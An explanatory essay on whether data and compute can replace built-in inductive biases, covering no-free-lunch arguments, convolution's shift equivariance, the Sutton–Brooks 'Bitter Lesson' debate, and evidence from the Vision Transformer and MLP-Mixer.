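# Inductive bias versus scale: whether data and compute can replace built-in assumptions

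## Why a learner needs assumptions, and how convolution builds one in

In machine learning, a program learns a rule from examples and applies it to new cases. Many rules fit any given set of examples but disagree about other cases, so the program needs some other basis for choosing one. Researchers call this basis its *inductive bias*. A designer can supply some of this bias through a *built-in prior*, a model structure chosen before training to favor certain rules. The standard example is convolution, an operation that makes an image-recognition network treat every part of a picture in the same way.

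AI researchers have long disagreed about whether such design is worth the effort. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has argued that general methods using ever more computation are the most effective in the long run, and one well-known image model, the Vision Transformer, omits most of the assumptions that convolution builds in. The disagreement is about how much bias people should build in by hand, since it has been clear since 1980 that a learner needs some.

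### Why a learner without bias cannot generalize

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell (1980), in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the training examples. One source of bias is the language in which the learner states its generalizations, because a learner cannot arrive at a rule it cannot express. The set of all rules it can express is its *hypothesis space*. The other source is the search procedure, which determines which of these rules the learner chooses when several fit the data. Gordon and desJardins (1995), in *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*, call the first representational bias and the second procedural bias.

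An object with five yes/no features can be written as a string such as 10110, so there are 2^5 = 32 possible objects. A concept is any subset of these, the objects for which the right answer is "yes", so there are 2^32 concepts, about 4.3 billion. If we allow only rules that require each feature to be 1, require it to be 0, or ignore it, there are 3^5 = 243 rules, which can express about one concept in 18 million.

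With this restriction, a learner can generalize from just three examples. Suppose 10110 and 10001 are positive and 00110 is negative. The positive examples differ in their last three features, so any rule that covers both must ignore those features. To exclude the negative example, the rule must also require the first feature to be 1. Only two of the 243 rules fit all three examples. One requires the first feature to be 1 and the second to be 0, and the other requires only that the first be 1. They agree on 21 of the 29 unseen objects and differ on the eight that begin with 11.

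The restricted language can't express most concepts, such as "the first two features are equal". If 11000 and 00000 are positive, every rule in the language that covers both also covers 10000, so once a teacher labels 10000 negative, no rule fits the examples. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982), in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, treated this as a fundamental difficulty with any fixed language and proposed ways for a program to extend its own.

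Without the restriction or any search preference, a learner can only look up the examples it has stored. All 4.3 billion concepts are then in play, and 2^29 of them, about 537 million, fit the same three examples. If one of these concepts includes an unseen object x, removing x gives another concept in the space, because the space contains every subset. The new concept still fits the training examples, because x is not among them. Putting x back recovers the original, so the remaining concepts form pairs in which one includes x and the other excludes it. A majority vote on x is therefore an exact tie. This holds for every unseen object and any amount of data. Even after 31 of the 32 objects, two concepts remain, and only one of them includes the last object.

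The same argument works when there are more than two possible answers, as Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) prove in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. If a function assigns one of k values to each of n inputs and a learner has seen m of them, then k^(n−m) functions fit, and exactly k^(n−m−1) of those give any particular value at any particular unseen input. In their example, n = k = 19, and a learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, then must predict where 0 goes. Almost anyone would answer 0, but x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, with arithmetic modulo 19, fits the three points equally well and sends 0 to 9. About 288 quintillion functions fit, split evenly among the 19 possible answers.

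Ebtekar and colleagues show that relying on experience to teach us which functions to expect only moves the problem back a step. If we treat each past problem as one training example and the next problem as the unseen case, the same count applies. They use evolution as an example, imagining a population of creatures that are each wired to compute some function, in a world that kills those that answer wrongly. If the first generation contains every possible function in equal numbers, the survivors of three days of selection do no better than chance on the fourth, though selection can strengthen a bias that is already there.

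### What the result leaves open

The *no-free-lunch theorems*, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s, show that all learning methods have the same average error on unseen cases when every possible problem counts equally. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate this with eight kinds of oatmeal, each hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not. If a learner knows whether six of them taste good, four possibilities remain for the other two. Whatever the learner predicts, it is entirely right in one of the four, half right in two and entirely wrong in one. Its average error is therefore 1/2, as is that of every other method. Practitioners often compare methods by cross-validation, which means testing each on data held back from training and keeping the best. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the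 No Free Lunch theorems?*, points out that, over all possible problems, keeping the *worst* method instead gives the better result just as often.

The theorems do not show that every problem needs a learner tailored to it by someone who knows the field, although people have drawn that conclusion from them. They average over all labelings with equal weight, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald observe amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Wolpert himself treats the uniform average as a mathematical tool and does not recommend it as a belief about the world. But he warns that knowing real problems are not uniformly distributed is not enough to choose an algorithm, because they have to be non-uniform in a way that suits the algorithm.

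Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, try to describe that direction using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. Real datasets compress well, but nearly all random labelings are incompressible, because the chance that a random string of bits can be shortened by k bits or more is at most 2^(1−k). Neural networks also have a bias toward simplicity. Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, turned each row into a small picture with one pixel per column, and trained a convolutional network on the pictures. Neighboring pixels had no meaningful relationship, so the network's image-specific design was useless or harmful. The network still predicted well, and a theoretical limit on its error, based only on how far the trained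 network could be compressed, came close to the measured error. They also sampled sequences from untrained GPT-2 language models with random weights and found that simple sequences were exponentially more common than complicated ones.

So a learner needs a bias, but that bias need not be knowledge of the domain. It can be a general preference for simple functions, and the same preference may work in many domains.

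Philosophers have objected to treating "simple" as if it meant "reasonable" here. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) note in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that a function with a short description in one language may have a long one in another. Classical learning theory does have a theorem linking simplicity to good generalization, but it concerns the simplicity of a whole class of models, measured by how flexibly the class can fit arbitrary data. Sterkenburg et al. know of no comparable theorem for individual functions. Preferring simple functions is then a substantive assumption about the data.

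The nearest thing to a counterexample is a bound that Andrew Gordon Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, puts at the center of his case. Give each hypothesis h a weight P(h) before seeing any data, with the weights summing to at most 1. Then for n independent examples, and errors measured between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √[(log(1/P(h)) + log(1/δ)) / 2n].

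If short programs get large weights, a compressible model that fits its training data must also do well on new data from the same source. Wilson cites a bound of this kind that guarantees, with 95% probability, that a network with millions of parameters misclassifies at most 16.6% of images in CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small photographs. Sterkenburg and colleagues answer that the inequality holds for any choice of weights and is useful only when models that fit the data happen to have large weights. They are right, and Mitchell made the same point. But this does not contradict the empirical finding that the data people care about do compress under ordinary programming languages.

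### Hard constraints and soft preferences

Wilson focuses on the form a bias takes. A *hard* bias, which he calls a restriction bias, removes hypotheses from the space by limiting the language in which generalizations can be expressed. A *soft* bias keeps all the hypotheses and ranks them through the preferences used in the search.

Wilson's running example is fitting a curve with a polynomial. The standard textbook choice is to allow only low powers of x, which is a hard bias. He instead allows high powers but penalizes them, adding Σ γ^j w_j² to the training error, where w_j is the coefficient of x^j and γ is greater than 1. The penalty grows with the power, so the fit curves only when a straight line would not match the data well. In his tests on three curves of different complexity, a 15th-order polynomial with this penalty matched or beat both a 2nd-order one and an unpenalized 15th-order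 one at every training set size.

The same approach would work for the learner that sorts objects by five features. It could keep all 4.3 billion concepts, try the 243 simple rules first, and go on to "the first two features are equal" if those fail. It would still need a ranking of the remaining concepts. Wilson concludes that hard restrictions are unnecessary and arguably undesirable, since real data may follow a regularity only approximately. His main example of a hard bias is convolution.

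### How convolution works

The most basic neural network is the *multilayer perceptron* (MLP), a stack of fully connected layers. Each unit computes a weighted sum of all its inputs, using its own weights, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. To give an MLP an image, a programmer flattens the grid of pixels into a list, so the network has no information about which pixels were neighbors. *Convolutional Neural Networks*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, shows that if the pixels of every image are scrambled in the same way, a retrained MLP reaches the same accuracy as before, even though the images now look like static to a person.

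An MLP also needs many weights. Suppose a fully connected layer takes a grayscale image of 32×32 pixels and outputs a grid of the same size. It has 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs, with one weight for each input-output pair, or 1,048,576 weights in all.

A *convolutional network* cuts this number down by two assumptions. The first is locality: each output looks only at a small patch of the image around its own position. With patches of 3×3 pixels, that leaves at most 9 × 1,024 = 9,216 weights. The second is weight sharing: every output applies the same nine weights to its patch. Those nine numbers form a *filter*, which slides over the image and computes at each position (i, j)

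y[i, j] = Σ w[a, b] · x[i + a, j + b], with a and b running over −1, 0 and 1.

The whole layer now has nine weights. A practical layer uses many filters, each detecting a different local pattern, and usually adds a constant to each filter's output. Kunihiko Fukushima built networks from repeated local detectors in 1980, and in 1989 Yann LeCun and collaborators trained such a network end to end to read handwritten ZIP codes.

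Weight sharing has a consequence that one can check in a line. Move the image s pixels to the right, so that the new image is x′[i, j] = x[i, j − s]. The filter's output on it is

y′[i, j] = Σ w[a, b] · x[i + a, j + b − s] = y[i, j − s],

which is the old output moved s pixels to the right. The step works because w does not depend on position; an MLP, with separate weights everywhere, offers no such guarantee. In one dimension, take the row 0, 0, 3, 5, 0, 0, 0, 0 and a filter that subtracts each number from the one after it. The output is 0, 3, 2, −5, 0, 0, 0. Shift the row one place to the right and the output becomes 0, 0, 3, 2, −5, 0, 0.

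This property is *equivariance*: transforming the input transforms the output in the corresponding way, or f(g·x) = g·f(x), where g is the transformation. A stack of equivariant layers is also equivariant, because shifting the input to one layer shifts its output, which is the input to the next. Kondor and Trivedi proved a converse in *On the Generalization of Equivariance and Convolution in Neural Networks* (2018). For a broad family of transformations, a feed-forward network is equivariant layer by layer only if its linear maps are convolutions in a suitably general sense. Ordinary convolution is equivariant only to shifts. Cohen and Welling show in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2016) that rotating an image and then applying a filter generally gives a different result from applying the filter first and then rotating.

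*Invariance* is a different property, in which the output does not change at all: f(g·x) = f(x). Labeling an image "cat" wherever the cat sits requires invariance, which convolution alone does not give. Networks become approximately invariant through *pooling*, which replaces each small block of outputs with a single number, often the largest. If the strongest response in a 2×2 block moves to another cell of that block, the maximum stays the same, but if it crosses into the next block, the pooled output changes. Taking the maximum over the whole output removes position altogether, and in the row of numbers above it gives 3 before and after the shift.

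Real networks are not perfectly equivariant either, because objects can shift past the edge of the picture and filters at the border lack a full patch of input. Wilson also cites aliasing, the distortion that occurs when a network samples a fine pattern too coarsely.

These assumptions limit which functions the network can represent. A convolutional layer is a fully connected layer with most weights fixed at zero and the rest tied together, so a large enough MLP can express everything the convolutional network can, and much more. Wilson describes a soft version of these constraints, which starts from the MLP and penalizes nonzero values in the weights a convolutional network would lack and differences between the weights it would share.

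### Supplying the same assumption through data

A designer can also keep the MLP unchanged and alter its training data. *Data augmentation* means adding shifted, flipped or rotated copies of the training examples, with labels to match. Shifting an image by up to four pixels in each direction yields 80 new copies, all with the original's label, and a network that fits them has learned something about shifts. The knowledge still comes from a person, who decides which alterations preserve the label. Mirroring is harmless for pictures of cats, but with letters it teaches the network that b and d are the same.

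Augmentation gives a weaker guarantee than an equivariant architecture, though. It samples some of the transformed examples, while the architecture constrains all of them (Patel and Soltanalian, 2026, *The Structure Gap*). An MLP trained on shifted cats may not treat a shifted teapot correctly.

Patel and Soltanalian calculate exactly, for one problem, how much data it takes to make up for structure that a learner lacks. The task is to recover a hidden signal from m noisy measurements, where the signal and the noise are Gaussian and the measurements depend linearly on the signal. A method that is given the model of how the measurements arise achieves the lowest possible error. A method that has to estimate the best linear rule from N examples has an expected error 1 + m/(N − m − 1) times as large. With 32 measurements, this error is twice the minimum after 65 examples, 10% above it after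 353, and 1% above it after 3,233. No finite N closes the gap, but in this problem, where the learner's hypothesis space already contains the right answer, the gap soon becomes too small to matter for most purposes.

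## The argument between Sutton and Brooks

The best-known argument for leaving domain knowledge out of AI systems is a short essay that Rich Sutton posted on his website on March 13, 2019. Six days later Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose companies made the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several factory robots, posted an even shorter rebuttal. Both argued from the history of the field and reported no experiments. Much of their disagreement is about what counts as human knowledge and the drawbacks of building it in.

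### Sutton's case for general methods

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) thinks most AI researchers have worked as if the computation available to them were fixed, in which case adding knowledge about the problem is one of the few ways to improve a system. But the price of computation falls exponentially, so far more becomes available over a period slightly longer than a typical project, and methods that can use it overtake the rest.

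Sutton claims that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, but that progress then levels off and the knowledge can even hinder it. This is partly because researchers who spend their time encoding what they know aren't developing general methods, and they grow attached to their approach. Encoded knowledge also complicates a system, making it less able to exploit more computation. He concedes that knowledge and computation "need not run counter to each other", but says that in practice they tend to.

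Sutton thinks the methods that can keep improving are learning and search, in which a program examines many possible moves or solutions. He gives four examples. Chess researchers tried to capture how people understand the game, but the program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive search. In Go, the approach that succeeded 20 years later combined search with learning from self-play. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defense research agency, statistical models beat systems that used knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and other features.

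Sutton bases his advice on these cases. He argues that the contents of minds are too complex for researchers to write down, so researchers should stop building in simple accounts of space, objects, other agents or symmetries. They should build in only the methods that let a system discover such things for itself. Sutton objects to built-in priors about the world. He can't be objecting to all inductive bias, since a learning rule or a search procedure also favors some answers over others.

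### How well the examples fit

Chess is a less clear example than the essay suggests. Michael Nielsen, a self-described outsider who wrote notes on the essay, went back to an account by three of the builders of Deep Blue, the program that beat Kasparov. At its peak, Deep Blue evaluated about 200 million positions per second, but it judged each one using roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from expert knowledge of chess, including analysis of games its predecessors had lost. For instance, a rook is worth more on a column that no pawn blocks. Deep Blue gave the rook about half of that bonus if the blocking pawn was in a position to capture an enemy pawn, and its builders considered this rule critical in the second game of the match. Nielsen calls the system a hybrid of search and knowledge.

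Nielsen accepts that a later program, AlphaZero, supports Sutton. It had no hand-designed features and learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself, starting from the rules. Nielsen guesses that the same approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue on 1997 hardware, though he admits he has no evidence. That would still fit Sutton's pattern, in which knowledge helps first and computation wins later. But Nielsen complains that "later" could mean five years or a hundred, so the pattern doesn't help someone choose a method for the next decade.

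Sutton picked four problems on which general methods had won, so his examples don't show how often that happens. Nielsen points out that in factoring large integers, better algorithms devised by people have contributed far more than faster chips. He also quotes Danilo Rezende of Google DeepMind, who credited rapid progress in fields such as protein folding to combining machine learning with domain knowledge, including symmetries. Rezende thought Sutton's lesson applies more where such knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically.

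### Both sides claim convolution

Sutton says the vision networks that replaced hand-designed detectors build in "only" convolution and a few invariances, and easily outperform the older systems. Rodney Brooks begins his objections in *A Better Lesson* with the same networks. He says people designed the networks' front end to handle the fact that an object can appear anywhere in the frame. He considers it pedantic to make a network learn this for itself, and expects that doing so would increase the computation needed for learning by many orders of magnitude.

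Whether Sutton's "only" is fair depends on what convolution is compared with. A convolutional filter has far fewer built-in assumptions than a hand-designed edge detector, because training sets its weights, but far more than an MLP. Sutton is comparing convolution with the methods that came before it, and Brooks is comparing it with a network that has to learn everything. Taken literally, though, Sutton's advice would rule out convolution, because equivariance to shifts is a symmetry and he lists symmetries among the things not to build in.

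Sutton still holds to that advice. According to Hu (2026), in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿* ("Turing Award winner Richard Sutton"), he said in a speech in Shanghai in July 2026 that three-dimensional space and the laws of physics are features of one particular world, and that an agent should learn them from its own actions, observations and rewards.

In 2019, a reader who replied to Brooks's post thought both men were right. The reader wrote that knowledge should be encoded so that it rules out incorrect solutions without ruling out correct ones, and that how to do this is far from obvious. Convolution is attractive because it seems to come close to this. Researchers later tested Brooks's prediction about the disadvantages of removing convolution.

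### Moving the human work elsewhere

Brooks's next example is color constancy, people's ability to see an object as the same color under different light. He argues that image networks lacked it and made mistakes as a result. One network trained for self-driving cars mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. No person would do this, because people know that stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. He thought tens of millions of training images were too few to teach a network how the color of a pixel relates to the color of an object.

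A single mistake by a single network is weak evidence that color constancy was the missing ingredient, and a later essay by Brooks fits poorly with that explanation. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), he recalls that image labeling took off when researchers removed explicit stages for finding lines, shape, shading and color constancy. He says that leaving as much as possible to learning was critical to the success.

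Brooks's more durable point in 2019 was that collecting more images, the obvious remedy, builds in human knowledge just as much as adding a color constancy stage would. People have to assemble the training set and encode in its labels what they want the system to learn. He also counts designing a network and a training regime for each new problem as building in knowledge. He calls it "sleight of hand" to claim that such a system succeeds without human help.

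This argument is right that labeling takes human work, but it overstates how much knowledge the work requires. An engineer who writes a color constancy stage has to understand how lighting changes the color of a pixel, while someone who labels a photograph "stop sign" doesn't. Sutton's essay was about researchers' attempts to write down their understanding of a domain. Labeling may take more hours, but it doesn't require that understanding.

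Brooks also observes that a person may need only a handful of examples where a network needs billions, so something must be missing. A learner that needs few examples must have a strong inductive bias that suits its world, but this doesn't explain how it got that bias. Another reader replied that hundreds of millions of years of evolution gave animals their complex brain structure. If so, the structure exists, as Brooks would expect, but evolution found it by trial and error, which is how Sutton would like AI systems to get theirs.

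### Whether language models follow the lesson

Large language models, which learn to predict text from vast amounts of human writing, became the main test of Sutton's essay after 2019. Many people in the industry have cited the essay as a reason to build them. In September 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, asked him whether they were right to cite it. Sutton answered that the models use massive computation but also build in a lot of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience, by trying things and seeing what happens, to overtake them. If that happens, language models will be another example of researchers relying on human knowledge for too long.

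Patel asked why researchers couldn't start with a language model and let it learn from experience afterward. Sutton said that this wasn't a bad idea in principle but had always turned out badly in practice, because people get locked into the human-knowledge approach. As a counterexample, Patel cited language models trained by trial and error on mathematics problems, which had already produced a gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is closer to ordinary planning, in which a program works out the consequences of known rules, whereas in the physical world a system has to learn the consequences of its actions. That reply narrows his claim considerably. If the lock-in is only psychological, it may not recur, and the models Patel described had already begun to learn from something other than human text.

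In 2026 Sutton gave a similar verdict in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a Sequoia Capital podcast episode with Javed, the co-founder of his new company, Oak Lab. Sutton called language models a positive example of the bitter lesson because they used enormous amounts of computation, and a negative one because the supply of human text eventually limits them. Both men rejected synthetic data, training examples generated by programs, as a way around this limit. Javed asked who would produce the data if the engineers at all the big AI companies went on vacation. He argued that people's expertise remains the bottleneck because they decide which synthetic data is good.

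This is very close to what Brooks said about labeled images in 2019. Both sides now agree that a training set can contain human knowledge. Brooks concludes that AI has always depended on such knowledge, while Sutton concludes that researchers have not yet tried hard enough to do without it.

Sutton has also come close to Brooks's 2019 view of where good generalization comes from. When Patel asked him about it, he said, "The researchers did it." In his account, gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error, finds some solution to the problems in the training data. If many solutions exist, nothing in the algorithm favors one that will work on new cases, so people keep adjusting the system until they find one that does. This overstates the case, because neural networks have a general bias toward simple functions, which no one has to add for each new problem.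 Sutton's remedy also differs from Brooks's, because he wants algorithms that produce good generalization automatically.

Sutton credits some systems that contain a language model with true discovery. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* covers a 2026 speech in which he named AlphaProof, which proves theorems, and Claude Code, which writes programs. Such systems can use a proof checker or a test run to find out which of their attempts work, and he thinks purely generative models lack this kind of evaluation. He also named AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, although protein folding is one of the fields in which Rezende credited built-in domain knowledge.

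### Engineered inputs and the problem of touch

In his September 2025 essay, Brooks answered Sutton by name and widened his argument from images to speech and language. Engineers describe many of these systems as learning "end to end", from raw input to final output, but Brooks argued that people choose what the input and output are. Before a speech recognizer receives the signal from a microphone, engineers typically boost the high frequencies, cut the signal into overlapping frames of about 25 milliseconds and split each frame into frequency bands. Telephone engineers developed these techniques to preserve whatever a human listener needs. Image networks receive pixels arranged in a grid, which restores the information about which pixels were neighbors, and then apply convolution.

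For language models he points to tokens, the roughly 50,000 words and word fragments into which a program divides English text, and to embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for them. In GPT-3 each token becomes 12,288 numbers. This is the weakest of his three cases. He himself explains that statistics on a large body of text determine the tokens and that training fills in the numbers. People came up with splitting words into parts and chose the length of the lists, but linguists once tried to build in much more.

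Brooks went over this history to make a forecast about robots. The companies Figure and Tesla want humanoid robots to learn manual skills from video of people doing household tasks. Brooks thinks this will fail because video leaves out touch. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, around 1,000 of them at each fingertip. In one laboratory demonstration, a person took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After an anesthetic numbed their fingertips, the same person took about four times as long. Engineers had been recording and transmitting sound and images for a century before anyone trained a network on them, but they have no comparable experience with touch.

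Brooks has kept to this view. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) predicts that the dexterity of deployed robots will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from the summer of 2026, he still put the general availability of dexterous robot hands no earlier than 2030 and described much of what companies show in public as "humanoid theater".

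Even if Brooks is right about robots, that would not weaken Sutton's argument much, because a robot hand without touch sensors lacks data that neither built-in knowledge nor computation can fully replace. Sutton also wants robots to learn by doing rather than from video of people, though someone will still have to decide what those robots can feel. In *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿* ("A conversation with Sutton, the father of reinforcement learning"), an interview with Jin (2026), he described a "robot kindergarten" in Beijing, a project to build robots sturdy enough to survive months of trial and error.

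### Chips, power and time

Sutton's argument depends on computation continuing to get cheaper, and Brooks doubted that it would. In 2019 he reported that some computer architects saw the doubling time for computation on a single chip stretching from one year to twenty. Chips also stopped following Dennard scaling around 2006. Until then, smaller transistors had used proportionally less power, so a chip could get faster without using more electricity. Brooks wrote that a self-driving car's computers use about 2,500 watts and a human brain uses 20.

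The length of Sutton's "long run" depends heavily on the doubling time. Suppose that learning some regularity from data takes 1,000 times as much computation as building it in. If the price of computation halves every 18 months, then in about 15 years learning it will cost what building it in costs today. If the price halves every 20 years, that will take about 200 years. Brooks's figure is for a single chip, though, while Sutton's argument concerns the cost per unit of computation, which can keep falling for other reasons. Nielsen listed better specialized hardware and three-dimensional chips, and guessed that a further millionfold improvement might come over a few decades. He also expected organizations to spend far more on training each network, which would increase the computation used even if prices didn't fall.

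Brooks had warned that rising costs were pushing AI beyond the reach of universities and that this was not a sustainable way to make further progress. In 2025 he could support his point about costs with the massive energy and server requirements of current systems. But the progress came anyway, and Brooks himself writes that language models went beyond anything anyone had been expecting.

Sutton now shares Brooks's worry about power. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he left the company Keen in July 2026 to found Oak Lab, aiming to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, the figure Brooks had used for the brain. Sequoia Capital's hosts asked how he would run a trillion-parameter model on so little. Javed admitted that it is impossible with current technology, since just holding that many parameters in memory would probably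 take more than 20 watts. Sutton answered that computing power doubles every 18 months, so a system that needs 2,000 watts today would need 20 in ten years. That would require the energy used per calculation to halve every 18 months, and the end of Dennard scaling is a reason to doubt that it will.

He may need the help of hardware designers. He told Jin that conventional computers waste energy moving data between memory and processor, and that a parallel design that leaves the data in place would save much of it. Brooks had objected to special-purpose chips in 2019. They save power by fixing a particular network structure in the hardware, so a new kind of problem may require a new chip, and people have to work out which shortcuts are safe. A more general parallel machine might handle new kinds of problems without a new chip, but people would still have to design it.

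### Where to count human effort

Brooks ends his 2019 post by proposing that we judge AI methods by everything a solution takes, including the human ingenuity that goes into data, networks and chips, and the carbon emissions. He says every solution so far has needed substantial ingenuity. Sutton could accept this and still hold to his lesson, because he is asking how a method improves. He told Sequoia Capital that "fancy algorithms" are welcome if they scale with computation, and that he wants to avoid methods that scale with human input.

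The same design can rank differently on the two measures. People have to label each new image, so the work of labeling grows with the dataset. Convolution took a few researchers some years to develop, and everyone since has used it with almost no extra human work. Convolution therefore does well on Brooks's measure, and it should do well on Sutton's too, unless the assumption behind it limits what a network can learn from more data. Neither Sutton nor Brooks quantified that limit or the human work each approach requires.

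The comparison would also change if human effort were no longer scarce. Patel asked Sutton what would happen to the lesson once AI systems can do AI research, since the number of researchers would then grow as fast as computation, and millions of them could build specialized solutions by hand. Sutton doubted that more expert knowledge would help, even if AI systems supplied it, because AlphaZero had improved on its predecessor by using less. But he called the lesson "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and said that what held for 70 years need not hold for the next 70.

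## What happened when image models dropped convolution

A year after Brooks defended convolution, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues at Google (2020) built an image model without most of convolution's assumptions. In *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words*, they adapted the Transformer, the design behind large language models, to accept pictures, changing it as little as they could. Their *Vision Transformer* (ViT) slightly outscored the best convolutional networks in their comparison and took less computation to train.

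### How the Vision Transformer works

A Transformer takes a sequence of vectors as input, so the model first has to turn the image into one. It cuts a 224×224-pixel image into 196 patches of 16×16 pixels, arranged in a 14×14 grid. With three color values per pixel, each patch is a list of 768 numbers. The model multiplies this list by a matrix of learned weights, which is the same for every patch. It then adds a *position embedding*, a learned vector specific to the patch's place in the grid. Without position embeddings, the network would have no information about how the patches were arranged.

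*Self-attention* then lets the patches exchange information. From the vector of each patch i, a layer computes a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i, all by multiplying with learned matrices. The new vector for patch i is

Σ_j a_ij v_j, where a_ij = softmax_j(q_i · k_j / √d).

Here d is the length of the queries and keys, and the softmax turns the scores for patch i into positive weights that add up to 1. A patch in one corner can therefore draw on a patch in the opposite corner in the first layer. With 3×3 filters, information takes many layers to travel that far. Each ViT layer runs 12 or 16 of these operations in parallel and then applies a small MLP to every patch separately.

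Using patches instead of pixels reduces the computation. Self-attention compares each element with every element, including itself, so 196 patches require 38,416 comparisons, while the 50,176 individual pixels would require about 2.5 billion.

Some assumptions about images remain. Cutting the picture into squares groups neighboring pixels together, and the model shares weights by applying the same patch matrix and the same MLPs at every position. When engineers fine-tune the model (train it briefly on a specific task) with larger pictures, they also stretch the position embeddings to fit the new grid. But self-attention has no built-in preference for nearby patches, and before training the position embeddings contain no information about which patches are neighbors.

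### The data and compute tests

Dosovitskiy and colleagues compared ViTs with ResNets, the standard convolutional networks of the time. They pre-trained each network on a large collection of labeled images, then tested it on other tasks, mainly ImageNet, a set of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories.

To test how much data each design needed, "An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words" trained models on random subsets of 9, 30 and 90 million images from JFT-300M, Google's private collection of about 300 million labeled images. A ResNet was much more accurate than a ViT of similar compute when both were trained on 9 million images, but the ViT was more accurate with 90 million or more. The same reversal occurred with a larger ResNet and a larger ViT. On the small subsets, the ViTs overfitted more, fitting the training images in ways that did not carry over to new ones.

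The larger of two ViT models did better than the smaller only when pre-trained on more data. After pre-training on ImageNet alone, a ViT with 307 million weights scored 76.5% on ImageNet, below the 77.9% of one with 86 million. After pre-training on JFT-300M, the larger model scored 87.1% and the smaller 84.2%.

The compute test used 18 networks trained on the full JFT-300M. Averaged over five tasks, ViTs needed two to four times less computation than ResNets to reach the same accuracy. On ImageNet alone, the largest ResNet needed about twice as much computation as the large ViT for nearly the same accuracy. The ResNet reached 87.2% with 3,306 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is 10^18 operations), and the ViT reached 87.1% with 1,567.

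Five of the 18 models were hybrids, in which a ResNet processed the image and passed its output to a Transformer. A small hybrid that used 106 exaFLOPs scored 84.9%, higher than a plain ViT that used 224. At around 1,600 exaFLOPs, a hybrid and a plain ViT both scored 87.1%, so the benefit of convolution disappeared with more computation. This matches much of what Sutton's essay describes, except that the built-in knowledge did no harm at the larger scale.

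The ViT learned the two-dimensional layout of images from data. After training, patches close together in the image had similar position embeddings, as did patches in the same row or column. Supplying the layout by hand gave no improvement. In a quick test with five labeled examples per category, the ViT scored 61.4% without position embeddings, 64.2% with embeddings that numbered the patches in a single sequence, and 64.0% with separate row and column embeddings. Some attention operations in the early layers also concentrated on nearby patches, much as a convolutional filter does. This was less pronounced in the hybrids, whose convolutional layers had already processed local detail.

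### Brooks's forecast

Brooks had predicted that making a network learn to handle shifts would take many orders of magnitude more computation, but the Google team measured a decrease. His prediction was wrong for the models people went on to build.

The ViT is only a partial test of it, though, because the model does not have to learn everything about shifts. If a picture moves by exactly 16 pixels, the same patches reappear one step along the grid, except at the edges, and the shared matrix turns them into the same vectors as before. Only the position embeddings differ. The model still has to learn how to handle smaller shifts and how much weight to give position. The test is also partial because Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured accuracy, which does not directly show how well the model learned to ignore shifts.

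A major drawback of dropping convolution was that the model needed more training data. With 9 million images, the ViT did worse than a ResNet that used similar compute, and more training on the same images might not have helped because the ViT was already overfitting.

Removing the patches as well would take far more computation, for a different reason. With single pixels as the units, self-attention has 65,536 times as many pairs to compare. *Scaling Laws in Patchification* (2025) describes experiments by Nguyen and colleagues with such pixel-level Transformers as promising. The extra computation comes from the way self-attention works, however, and is weak evidence of how hard it is to learn that objects can move.

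### MLP-Mixer

In 2021 many of the same researchers removed self-attention too. Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues (2021), in *MLP-Mixer*, kept the patches and arranged their vectors in a table X, with one row for each of the S patches and one column for each of the C numbers, or *channels*, that describe a patch. Each layer then does two things:

U[:, i] = X[:, i] + W₂ σ(W₁ LayerNorm(X)[:, i]), for each channel i = 1 … C

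Y[j, :] = U[j, :] + W₄ σ(W₃ LayerNorm(U)[j, :]), for each patch j = 1 … S

The W's are matrices of learned weights, σ is a simple nonlinear function, and LayerNorm rescales the numbers to a standard range. The first line mixes each channel's values across all the patches, so information can move around the image. The second line mixes the channels within each patch. In both lines, the layer adds the result to the input.

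Mixer needs no position embeddings, because W₁ has separate weights for each place in the grid. It still has far more structure than a plain MLP, because every channel uses the same W₁ and W₂, and every patch uses the same W₃ and W₄. In the base model, with 196 patches and 768 channels, one layer has about 4.9 million weights. A fully connected layer between two tables of that size would have about 22.7 billion.

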